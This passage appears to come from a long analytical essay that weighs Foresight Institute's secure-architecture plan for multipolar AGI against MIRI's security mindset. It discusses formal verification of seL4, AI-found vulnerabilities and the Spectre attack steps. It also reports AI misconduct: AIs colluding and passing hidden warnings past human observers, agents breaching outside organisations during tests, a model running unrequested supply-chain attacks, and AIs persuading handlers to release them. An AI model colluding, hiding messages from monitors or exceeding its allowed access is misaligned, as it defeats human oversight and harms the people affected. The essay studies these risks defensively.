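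The blogger doubts that bargaining between AGIs would go so smoothly. An AGI's values may not be written down anywhere in its code, and it could lie about which code it was running. AGIs at roughly human level would probably be bad at such bargains, so humans might have some time before the AGIs succeeded, though the blogger isn't sure what that time would be good for. But the American constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and AIs would have better tools for colluding.

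Foresight's own book contains evidence for this worry. In an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, an AI had unfavorable inside information about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to disclose, but it was free to talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers found the answer cryptic, but a second AI worked out the warning and gave investment advice based on it. Capabilities can keep two programs from communicating if nothing connects them, but they don't help much here, because the AI put the warning in a message it was allowed to send.

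*Gaming the Future* offers little advice on preventing collusion, so the blogger turns to Drexler, who had five suggestions:

- Ask several different systems to propose answers.
- Have a varied set of critics examine the answers, so that any one of them can expose a deception.
- Give proposers and critics separate and opposed objectives.
- Use fixed copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next.
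- Tell each system only what it needs to know for its task.

The approach depends heavily on using different models, because five copies of one model might all miss the same deception. The blogger thinks the burdens are bearable for somebody with a security mindset but doubts that ordinary developers would accept them without pressure. The blogger gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

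Foresight took up the problem a year later. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) describes a group that proposed simulating many AI agents to find out which conditions make collusion worse. The conditions it suspected included private channels and lasting identities, which let agents build relationships. The group suggested replacing agents regularly and giving them more varied goals. It also recognized that such measures could obstruct cooperation that people want, and that tools for detecting collusion are also surveillance tools.

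Like collusion, advanced weapons could threaten a balance of power. *ai offense defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that they might favour attackers even if the defenders' AIs were aligned.

### What people would have to trade

Peterson and colleagues raise the problem of bargaining power themselves. Civilisation serves people because they have skills or capital to offer in exchange. They expect human skills to have little or no economic value once AGI is widespread. The economy would grow very fast, so capital would earn enormous returns, but many people have no capital.

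Peterson and colleagues' remedy is Inheritance Day, which Drexler proposed in 1986. On one day, everyone alive would receive an equal share of the resources in space that nobody yet owns. People could trade their shares or leave them to their children, but there would be no second distribution. Because this takes nothing from existing owners, Peterson and colleagues hope it would meet less opposition than redistribution. They propose holding most of the wealth in trust and releasing it gradually, because most people have no experience of managing so much. They admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be.

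Space is large enough. Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk, calculated that one galaxy out of 100 billion would provide about 50 star systems for every person alive. But a title to a star system is useful only as long as those who could take the system choose to respect the title.

The Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the book's closing chapter, addresses this directly. Later intelligences will keep the arrangements they inherit if they expect to do better under them than by trying to overthrow them. An AI for which keeping the system is worth *K*, a successful revolt *W* and a failed one *L* will keep it as long as

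*K* > *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*,

where *p* is the chance that the revolt succeeds. If *K* is 60, *W* is 100 and *L* is 0, a revolt pays only when *p* is above 60%. A single AI among thousands of equals would have nothing like that chance, but most of them acting together might. Bargaining power therefore depends on preventing collusion. And because each AI compares only its own prospects, a coalition might keep the rules that protect AIs from each other and drop those that protect people.

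The blogger illustrates this with cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. Humans still cooperate to have them spayed, and the cats can't influence the decision. A reader of the republished book made a similar point about orangutans, which haven't gained much from voluntary trade among humans.

It can also be unclear which interactions count as voluntary. All computers give off waste heat, and the blogger asks whether an AI population large enough to warm the Earth would be imposing an involuntary interaction on the humans living there. The Foresight Institute chapter accepts that the meaning of "voluntary" is negotiated and may change. This is realistic, but it allows the stronger party to renegotiate the weaker party's protection.

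### Replacing insecure software from within

Foresight's plan also requires replacing most of the world's software. Peterson and colleagues don't think this needs much new research, because most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s. The obstacle is a software industry worth trillions of dollars that rests on foundations nobody can secure.

They propose a "genetic takeover", a term from A. G. Cairns-Smith's 1982 book on the origin of life. A new system first grows inside the old one, working with it rather than competing with it. Once the new system has spread widely enough, people start moving to it, and the old one becomes obsolete. Personal computers displaced mainframes in roughly this way. Building codes take a similar approach when they require earthquake strengthening as part of any home renovation. In 2017 there were several candidates for secure software, including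 a way of running Linux on top of seL4, but none was widely used.

Companies had little reason to change. Attackers mostly went after large targets, so a small firm could follow the usual practices and be safe enough, since it only had to be harder to attack than other firms. By the time it became a target, it had the money to manage its weaknesses without removing them. Peterson and colleagues expected even a disaster to produce more spending on familiar methods that don't work, because the better ones would look experimental in an emergency.

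They say that a security mechanism is very unlikely to spread if it costs 3% more than an insecure one. They cite no study for this figure, but it shows how little extra they expect anyone to pay for security. Their answer to hidden trap doors in hardware is a configurable chip on which software lays out the processor differently each time, so that a factory can't know where to put the trap door. Such a chip would perform at least ten times worse for its cost, and they call it "hopelessly unadoptable".

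Timing made this worse. Peterson and colleagues predicted that attack programs would learn to find new flaws while attacking a target, probably before AGI arrived. Such attacks would finally give people a reason to replace insecure software of every size, but they might also destroy so much of it that the world would have trouble building anything better. The takeover by secure software therefore has to be well advanced before these attacks begin.

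### Blockchains and the DAO

Their main hope was the blockchain industry, where such punishment had already begun. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that nobody can change it without the agreement of most of them. Bitcoin uses one for payments. Ethereum also runs programs, called smart contracts, that hold and move money by fixed rules. If someone steals from an insecure contract, usually nobody compensates its users. Peterson and colleagues argued that weak projects would fail early and in public, leaving an ecosystem of "bulletproof" survivors that could start the genetic takeover.

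Ethereum is also an exception to their 3% rule. They estimated that its performance was at least 10,000 times worse than the configurable chip's, and therefore at least 100,000 times worse than ordinary hardware's. People used it anyway because they wanted security. This suggests that a large performance loss doesn't always deter adoption, but it is less encouraging for spreadsheets or power grids, whose owners want something else.

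The best-known early failure was The DAO, short for "Decentralized Autonomous Organization", an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its code had passed an initial review, but in 2016 hackers exploited a known bug and took US$60 million worth of Ether, Ethereum's currency. The Ethereum community responded with a "hard fork", a software change that created a new version of the system in which the theft had never happened.

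Peterson and colleagues stress that Ethereum worked as intended and the fault was in the program. They think more review, or preferably a formal proof, would have caught it. They may be right, but a secure platform still executed the theft, so the incident gives little support to the hope that secure foundations will keep AI systems honest.

The fork troubled them more. They called it a "terrible precedent" for overriding the rules afterwards, because smart contracts were supposed to follow their code whatever anyone thought of the result. But nothing else worked for the victims, who got their money back because the participants could still agree to break their own rules. If most of the participants were AIs, the AIs would hold that power.

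Hostile conditions remove weak software, but surviving them shows only that a system has withstood the attackers it has met. Miller also has a commercial interest, as chief scientist of Agoric, a smart-contract company that helped sponsor the 2023 workshop.

### The position since 2017

Foresight has kept its main argument but changed some of the emphasis. In 2017 Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that AGI was more likely to arrive suddenly than slowly. They also pointed to OpenAI, then a young organisation that planned to distribute AI widely as a safety strategy. The later chapter on AI starts from a world of "centralized giants" with the resources to build ever more powerful systems, but suggests that AI might still continue as many specialised services. It also recommends encryption that lets companies train a model on each other's data without seeing it, and lets outside evaluators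 check a model without learning its secrets.

The book praises institutions that nobody planned, yet it recommends particular designs for property, enforcement and commerce. Its closing chapter considers whether this repeats the mistake of trying to lock in the future. It concludes that people have to act anyway, because a takeover or a war would leave later generations with no choices.

At a workshop in October 2022, Miller warned that civilisation's cooperation depended on computers with extremely bad security. He said that the damage had been limited by the effort human attackers needed, and that AI was already changing that. Duettmann and King's *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* records a proposal by Miller and others for a Norm Hardy Prize, named after the author of the confused deputy story. The proposed prize had the same amount and purpose as the one in Foresight's current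 *Secure AI* programme. The proposers reasoned that cooperation is voluntary only if people understand what they are agreeing to.

The 2023 workshop brought together about sixty people, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Duettmann and colleagues used the workshop to announce grants in three areas, citing the possibility that AGI would arrive sooner than expected. Two of the areas, security and "safe multipolar" scenarios with many AIs, follow from the 2017 argument. The third was neurotechnology, including attempts to copy a human brain in software. Foresight hoped such a copy would have human values because it came from a human, so part of the money went towards the alignment problem that Peterson and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

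Duettmann (2024) republished the book on LessWrong in a much simplified form, as *Gaming the Future*, and presented it as background to Foresight's AI grants and to d/acc, a movement started by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin expands the name as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". It means building technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power.

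Foresight's current grants for the hubs in San Francisco and Berlin have much the same purpose. Secure software and less concentrated computing power would be useful whether or not AIs can keep one another in check, so a funder can support this work without accepting the whole 2017 argument.

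## How secure systems have held up against capable attackers

Foresight's plan needs software that a superintelligent attacker can't break. Peterson and colleagues believe people can build it, because the security of a formally secure system is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker". They add that it could be finished well before anyone builds AGI. Two operating systems are useful tests of this view. The makers of seL4 proved its core correct, while the developers of OpenBSD, Coral's example of careful work, rely mostly on reviewing their code. Both projects fixed serious flaws in 2026. An AI model had found the OpenBSD flaw.

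### What the claim promises

A proof of security has the form

*A* → ∀*x*: *P*(*x*).

Here *A* stands for the assumptions, *x* for anything an attacker might do to the system, and *P*(*x*) means that the specified property still holds when the attacker does *x*. If the assumptions are true, no *x* can break the property, so even a more intelligent attacker can't find one that does. MIRI's Coral made the same point about an enemy's IQ, so Foresight and Yudkowsky agree on this.

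But an intelligent attacker can also look for a false assumption in *A*, or for a harm that *P* doesn't rule out. The claim's practical value therefore depends on how often the assumptions hold in real machines and how fully *P* covers what people care about.

Peterson and colleagues go further, expecting proofs like seL4's and the constant attacks on smart contracts to produce software that is secure against AGIs, though only the proofs could guarantee that security.

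### What people have proved about seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the code that has to run with full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Gernot Heiser, one of the project's leaders, cites a rule of thumb that programmers leave one to three bugs in every thousand lines. A system of 20 million lines would then have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, and a kernel of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30. That is a great improvement, but an attacker may need only one. Heiser notes that three commercial systems built on microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities.

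The central result about seL4 is a proof of functional correctness. It shows that everything the kernel's C code can do is something the specification allows:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

The seL4 proof rules out buffer overflows in the kernel, for example, because the specification contains no such behaviour. People worked out the proof, and a program checked each step. In that program, "sorry" marks a theorem assumed but not yet proved. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, and the project celebrates the date every year.

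The first proof took 11 person-years, leaving aside the work on reusable tools. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines for each line of code. The collection has since grown to well over a million lines and covers more properties:

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows |
| Integrity | No program can change data without permission |
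| Confidentiality | No program can read data without permission |
| Availability | No program can deny others the resources they are entitled to |
| Translation validation | The compiled machine code means what the proof takes the C code to mean |

The middle three matter because a kernel could follow a bad specification perfectly. Availability depends partly on an unusual way of handling memory. When a program's request uses memory inside the kernel, the program has to supply that memory from its own share, so a hostile program can use up its own memory but can't make the kernel run out.

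The last result removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, so the owner does not have to trust a program of several hundred thousand lines to translate the verified code correctly.

These results hold for particular versions of the kernel on particular processors. The seL4 Foundation has announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips, which Heiser was still expecting in March 2026. All the proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core, although most phones and laptops have several. They assume that the hardware behaves as described and that the small amount of assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct. An older version of seL4's own list of known caveats also excludes the management of caches, the small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.

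### Why the proof doesn't cover more

Heiser says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A typical conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as large, proving it correct in the same way would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Dividing the kernel into a thousand separate parts could in theory reduce this to 11,000 person-years. Heiser considers this sort of calculation highly optimistic, because the parts together would need a longer specification than the whole.

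Nobody is likely to prove Linux correct by this method, but developers can prove a small kernel correct and build the rest of the system from small components that the kernel isolates from one another. LionsOS, a system that Heiser's university built on seL4, has a driver for one network controller with 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same controller. Most components in one LionsOS design have fewer than 500 lines, and early experiments suggest that automated tools can verify such components one at a time.

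Old software can run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, where the kernel limits the damage it can do to everything else. Peterson and colleagues wanted this kind of coexistence, but adoption of seL4 has been slow. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because it provides so little, and says that most of the successful projects using it have involved its creators or their former students. It now runs in some military systems and, since 2024, in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO.

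### Attacks on vehicles that run seL4

DARPA also had people attack seL4, in a programme to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. In 2015 it gave a team of professionals six weeks to attack Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. The attackers started with control of a less important part of its software, but they couldn't break out of it or disrupt the helicopter's operation. Peterson and colleagues, writing about the programme's earlier results, said that no other software had withstood such an attack.

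At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to try to steal a drone. According to Heiser, nobody managed to compromise the seL4-based system.

These exercises are useful because they test things the proof assumes, such as whether the engineers connected the parts of the vehicle properly. The helicopter exercise also tested confinement, because the attackers started on the inside. But human hackers with six weeks are a poor substitute for a superintelligence, so the argument that security doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence still rests on the proof.

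### Flaws in seL4

The project has recently found serious flaws, and where they occurred shows how much the proof achieves. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one in a configuration that nobody had verified. The flaw had been present since version 4 and let a program crash the kernel on Intel-type processors when virtual machine support was on. An engineer at a company that uses seL4 reported and fixed it.

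The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) lists three more flaws. The worst was again in an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors. It could let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that managed it, run code of its choosing inside the kernel, which would defeat every protection on the computer.

The other two also affected verified configurations. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to clean the cache for memory that was no longer in use. This flaw existed in every earlier version. The proof didn't rule it out because it assumes that cache operations work correctly. On Arm processors running virtual machines, the kernel could fail to keep one register (a tiny store inside the processor) separate when it switched between programs. The proof also assumes that this switching works.

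So for those processors, *A* had been false all along. The theorem was still valid, but it didn't apply to the machines people were using. In March 2026 Heiser had written that verification implies the kernel can't crash, with the usual conditions about assumptions and hardware. Without those conditions, the claim would have been false for some verified systems.

Least authority limited the damage from the cache flaw. A program could cause the crash only if it had capabilities for rearranging memory, and the two standard toolkits for building systems on seL4 don't give these to their components. Systems whose designers granted these capabilities freely were exposed.

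The Foundation's next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit that the Foundation says strengthened the parts of the kernel the proofs don't cover. It thanks Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for reporting a number of the problems, but doesn't say whether a person or a model found them. The Foundation reports no errors in the proofs themselves in any of these releases. Given how many people and programs were looking, this is good evidence for the narrow version of Foresight's claim.

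### OpenBSD's record

OpenBSD's developers rely on careful review and have no comparable proof. VIKAS's *An AI Found a 27-Year-Old Bug in OpenBSD* reports two confirmed remote holes, flaws that let somebody break in over a network, in the default installation in the system's history. That record is unusually good, even though the default installation leaves out a great deal that users may add later.

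*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary network connections.

The flaw was in the code that keeps track of which data have arrived. When one computer sends another a long message, the receiver can report that it has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender then records a hole from 11 to 14 and sends those bytes again. Several small mistakes combined:

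1. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range made sense but didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, since reporting bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as reporting 1 to 10.
2. If one report both closed the only hole and opened a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to a record it had just deleted. This seemed impossible, because the start of the range would have to be below the old hole and also above every byte reported so far.
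3. The byte numbers start again from zero after 2³², and OpenBSD compared two of them by checking whether their difference was negative. For a starting number about 2³¹ away from the real ones, this method gave the wrong answer, and both impossible conditions came out true.
4. The kernel then wrote to an address that didn't exist, and the machine crashed.

The missing check is an example of what Felten called a harmless failure. OpenBSD's developers care about such failures more than almost anybody, but they missed this one for 27 years. It would hardly ever have come up by chance, because real traffic doesn't contain numbers that far apart.

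Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

OpenBSD's careful development still seems to have helped. The crash was the most serious problem the search found there, and it didn't let an attacker read data or take control. In FreeBSD, a related system, Mythos wrote an attack that gave a stranger on the network complete control of a file server. Each is a single result, and the searches may have differed in effort, so the comparison doesn't measure how much safer OpenBSD is. But it fits Coral's view that careful people sometimes fail, though much less badly than careless people.

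### How good the new attackers are

Programs could already find and exploit unknown flaws before 2026. In August 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between such programs (a later Foresight text wrongly gives the year as 2018). Those programs attacked software written for the contest, while Mythos attacked software that people use every day.

Anthropic staff put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and run experiments. They told each copy of the model to focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

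Mythos improved sharply on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic had both models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. In a test on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets, and the older models took control of none.

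A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, illustrates Coral's one-kilobyte example. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and numbers them. It used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice", which caused no trouble because ordinary frames have only a handful of slices. A frame with 65,536 slices would contain a real slice with that number, and the program would write outside its memory. Testers had fed FFmpeg millions of random videos over the years without hitting this case. Mythos found the flaw by analyzing the code, although Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a useful attack.

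Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and outsiders couldn't check much of it in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Experts hired by Anthropic examined 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations, mostly makers of important software.

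The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received a list of about twenty bugs with very few false alarms. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reports that only one was a confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. Curl has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no proof of correctness, so careful maintenance can evidently leave even a very good searcher with little to find. But such a result doesn't prove that no vulnerabilities remain, as the OpenBSD case shows.

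Using METR's data, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of software task AI models can complete in four out of five attempts was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in a year, and a system that is safe only if attackers are no better than last year's would not stay safe for long.

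### What the attacker can try instead

An attacker who can't defeat a proof may get further by attacking the hardware, and one way is to measure how long things take. Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018, works like this:

1. A processor reaches a check, such as whether a requested item is within a list. It guesses the answer and carries on working in order to save time.
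2. The attacker has prepared it to guess wrongly. The processor briefly reads a secret byte beyond the end of the list, and uses the value to choose one of 256 places in memory to load.
3. The processor notices its mistake and throws away the results, but the place it loaded is still in the cache.
4. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the secret byte.

The program never officially reads anything it shouldn't. The seL4 proof can't exclude leaks of this sort because its description of the processor deliberately leaves out timing. Version 9 of seL4 added defences against Spectre and the related Meltdown attack on Intel-type processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases*. Heiser says that research on a more general solution is under way. No proof about software holds if the hardware changes the software's data. This can happen with Rowhammer,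 which Heiser also mentions, where a program reads some memory so often that neighbouring bits change.

Better hardware can close some of these gaps. CHERI, which Peterson and colleagues listed among the promising foundations in 2017, builds capabilities into the processor. Each reference to memory carries limits that the hardware enforces, so an attempt to write past the end of a buffer stops the program. Davis (2026) claims in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* that CHERI would have helped against one flaw that an AI found. Davis works for a company called Capabilities Limited, so he isn't a neutral judge. CHERI probably wouldn't have prevented the OpenBSD crash, because it would have stopped the kernel, which also crashes the system.

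Safe programming languages have a similar limit. Mythos found a way for a virtual machine to corrupt the memory of its host, even though the host software was written in a language meant to prevent this. Like seL4's cache flaw, this one fell outside the guarantee, in one of the places where such software has to bypass the language's protection to deal with the hardware. Mythos couldn't turn it into a working attack.

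Attackers can also get in through the supply chain, either by putting trap doors in chips or by going after the people who write a machine's software. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web in September 2026, describes a pre-release test of OpenAI's newest flagship model. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A secure kernel wouldn't stop such an attack, because it would run whatever program the supplier delivered.

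A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Heiser says that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because their expectations aren't written in mathematics. The kernel can guarantee that only the purchasing agent has access to the company's account, but the theorem doesn't cover whether the agent should pay a particular bill. CaMeL had the same problem with an attacker's invoice. A speaker in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) similarly says that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved.

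Finally, owners can set up a secure system badly. According to seL4's caveats, the kernel guarantees isolation only between programs that are "adequately configured". An engineer who needs several processor cores or particular virtual-machine features may choose an unverified version, perhaps without realising how much protection this gives up. If the engineer mistakenly gives two programs a shared channel, the kernel will let them use it.

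### Persuading the people in charge

Bostrom argues that an AI could talk its handlers into releasing it. His argument would apply even to a machine with perfectly secure hardware and software, because the handlers are part of the trusted computing base and nobody has proved that they will behave securely.

Peterson and colleagues thought people were less gullible than this, though they list that among the assumptions their system relies on. Researchers have since run experiments close to the ones Peterson and colleagues proposed. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

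This makes the 2017 reply harder to accept, though it doesn't refute it. Somebody who gives to a charity hasn't been warned that the speaker is dangerous, and loses little by agreeing. A trained handler with strict orders should be harder to persuade, but has to resist in every conversation. If the AI had a 0.1% chance of succeeding in each conversation, independently of the others, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 conversations (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

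Secure architecture can partly address this by applying least authority to the handlers as well. A handler who has no means of releasing the AI can't be talked into it. The company could require several people to agree to a release, and keep those people from talking to the AI. This would make a direct release much less likely, but somebody has to act on the AI's answers or there would be no reason to run it. If it designs a drug or writes a program, its influence leaves the box when people use the result, through a channel they opened on purpose and that confinement was never meant to block.

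### The test environments of 2026

In 2026, AI agents got out of environments their makers meant to keep them in. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

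These incidents would count against Foresight's claim if the agents had broken a boundary that had been proved secure. Anthropic's case doesn't look like that, because a misconfigured test gives a model access that its testers didn't intend. OpenAI's case is harder to judge from outside. Still, its agents needed some route to another company's computers, and in a capability system they would have one only if somebody granted it or left a flaw that opened it. Neither environment confined its agents in Foresight's sense, and probably neither rested on a formally verified foundation.

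Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities shows how far ordinary practice is from that standard. It ran Mythos in a container with no Internet connection, a sensible precaution. But an ordinary container shares its host's kernel, so its trusted computing base includes the whole kernel, usually Linux, which has millions of lines of code. In the same series of tests, Mythos found ways to gain extra privileges on Linux. Such a container may hold a model that isn't trying to leave, or one that can't find the flaws, but its security depends on how intelligent the model is.

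## Cases where the two meanings meet

Many real precautions combine secure architecture with the security mindset. Anthropic's container, for example, was a weak form of secure architecture, and noticing that its safety depended on the host's kernel takes the security mindset.

| | Security mindset | Secure architecture |
|---|---|---|
| What is distrusted | The designer's own assumptions | Each component, whoever wrote it |
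| What is changed | The design, so that its safety needs fewer assumptions | What each component can reach |
| What counts as success | A short safety story whose assumptions are true | Damage that stays small when a component fails |
| Who must act | Whoever leads the design, from the start | Whoever builds the platform, and whoever hands out permissions |
| What is left unprotected | Whatever follows from an assumption nobody noticed | Anything a component can do with permissions it needs, and flaws in the trusted computing base |

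A programmer with no talent for security can write programs for a capability system, but somebody with that talent has to build the system itself.

### Qubes

In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral tells Amber that a secure operating system needs care across its whole attack surface: "You have to build all of it robustly!" Maxwell called her analogy with operating systems "flat out wrong" and gave Qubes as a counterexample. Qubes is an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines, so someone might open attachments from strangers in one and do their banking in another. If an attachment takes over the first machine, the attacker still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps the machines apart, to reach the bank account. Maxwell concluded that, to a first approximation, the designers need a perfect hypervisor but can accept an imperfect operating system. Coral seemed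 to him not to know about the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that its security depends on.

Somebody had found a way of looking at operating-system security that made it much more tractable, and he also thought there might be something similar for alignment. He suspected that MIRI might not look for it because MIRI depends on donations and so had an incentive to make the problem seem as hard as possible.

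A reader who had discussed the dialogue with Yudkowsky before he posted it saw no conflict. The reader didn't know much about Qubes, but said that dividing up a problem, separating trusted from untrusted parts and relying less on the untrusted ones sounded like ordinary MIRI practice. The example given was corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky had said that if alignment turned out to be surprisingly easy, one of the most likely reasons would be a concept of corrigibility that was good enough and that developers could easily train into a system.

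If an AI reliably accepted correction, people could survive many other mistakes in its design, much as someone using Qubes can survive opening a malicious attachment. But the hypervisor that protects Qubes users is a separate program that someone can review, while corrigibility would have to come from the same trained network as everything else the AI does. Another reader said that an AGI has no "friendly part", just as an operating system has no "secure part". Qubes suggests that an operating system can come close to having a secure part, but nobody has shown how to do the same for a neural network.

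A third reader admired Qubes but thought it supported Coral's argument, because its designers had put isolation ahead of everything else. They had accepted limits on the user interface, 3D graphics and ease of use, and as far as this reader knew, they had documented those limits before writing any code. The reader described the project leads as brilliant security people with "infinite internal political capital", which is roughly what Coral says Mr Topaz's company would need. Someone agreed in a reply that really secure software needs security as a goal from the beginning and people who understand it in charge.

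The same admirer of Qubes called it a mitigation, not a solution. Virtual machines can still leak information to each other through timing, and attackers sometimes break out of Xen, the hypervisor Qubes uses. Qubes also can't help if the flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data. For example, an attacker who takes over the browser used for banking is already in the same virtual machine as the banking data.

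Maxwell is partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a computer has 30 programs, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker take it over. If any of them could reach the bank account, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. With Qubes, only a flaw in the browser or the hypervisor could expose the account. If the hypervisor has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the total chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%. So Coral's rule is too broad if it means that every program on the machine must be robust. But most of the remaining 6% comes from the browser, and reducing that part requires a better browser, because another layer of isolation wouldn't help.

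### Permission by approved list

Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should use only methods its operator has approved was originally meant to remove the assumption that the operator will react in time. Suppose an AI discovers a dangerous method at midnight and the operator arrives at eight. If the operator relies on a list of forbidden methods, the AI may use the new method for those eight hours. A list of approved methods makes the AI wait, which delays its work by at most eight hours.

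The rule is also a form of least authority, since the AI starts with no permissions and receives only those somebody grants, like a program on a capability system. Whether the list of approved capabilities is secure architecture depends on what enforces it. In MIRI's first dialogue, Yudkowsky describes an AI that doesn't use capabilities until its operator has approved them, which could mean only that the AI itself follows the list. CaMeL's interpreter enforces its policy from outside the model, so the policy holds even when the model's output would violate it.

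Outside enforcement works on actions and may not recognise methods. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent email suppliers, and the agent discovers that it can frighten them into giving discounts. The mail system lets these emails through because they look like ordinary messages to approved addresses. To stop them, either the agent has to recognise that its method is new and ask before using it, or somebody has to read the emails and understand what they are doing. A list of methods can therefore be more precise than a list of permissions, but it depends more on the AI's cooperation.

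Both kinds of list assume that the operator understands what they are approving. An operator who receives 200 requests a day will probably start approving them out of habit, as people do with the dialog boxes Miller and his colleagues complained about.

### The agent that wastes its budget

Suppose the purchasing agent can spend $500 a day. It stays within this limit but spends the money on cheap printer cartridges that don't fit the company's printers. Nobody has attacked it, and the limit has worked as intended.

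Coral's questions about the merchant drones show what such a limit can achieve. Besides asking about cash and daily receipts, she asks whether the company could repay every customer if it lost everything in transit in one day, even a day when the drones traded much more than usual. She wants to know the largest loss the company could suffer before somebody noticed. For the purchasing agent, this is

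loss ≤ *c* × *d*,

where *c* is the daily limit and *d* is the number of days before somebody checks. Daily checks hold the loss to $500, while a check every 30 days allows $15,000. The limit sets only *c*, so the company also needs someone to look at what arrives.

A lower spending limit doesn't make the agent better at its job. If the agent wastes 40% of what it spends, a $500 daily limit leads to $200 of waste and $300 of useful purchases, and halving the limit halves both. To reduce the 40%, the company has to improve the agent or its instructions, perhaps by telling it which printers it is buying for.

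The finance director's limit on payments to suppliers also doesn't restrict the harm their goods can do after delivery. A $30 bottle of the wrong cleaning fluid could ruin a machine worth $100,000.

Even the limit depends on assumptions. The director may believe that the agent's purchases on any one day can't cost the company more than $500. This is false if the agent can sign contracts, since a five-year subscription at $40 a month counts as $40 today but commits the company to $2,400. Someone with the security mindset would ask what counts toward the $500, and the company might then count the whole commitment or stop the agent from signing contracts at all.

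Still, the limit gives the company time to find such mistakes. The company can learn that the agent ignores printer models after wasting money on only a few boxes of cartridges. Fixing faults as they appear is reasonable here because the losses are visible and the company can survive them.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI had much more at stake when it proposed new rules for its own training on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its attempts. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument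 that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

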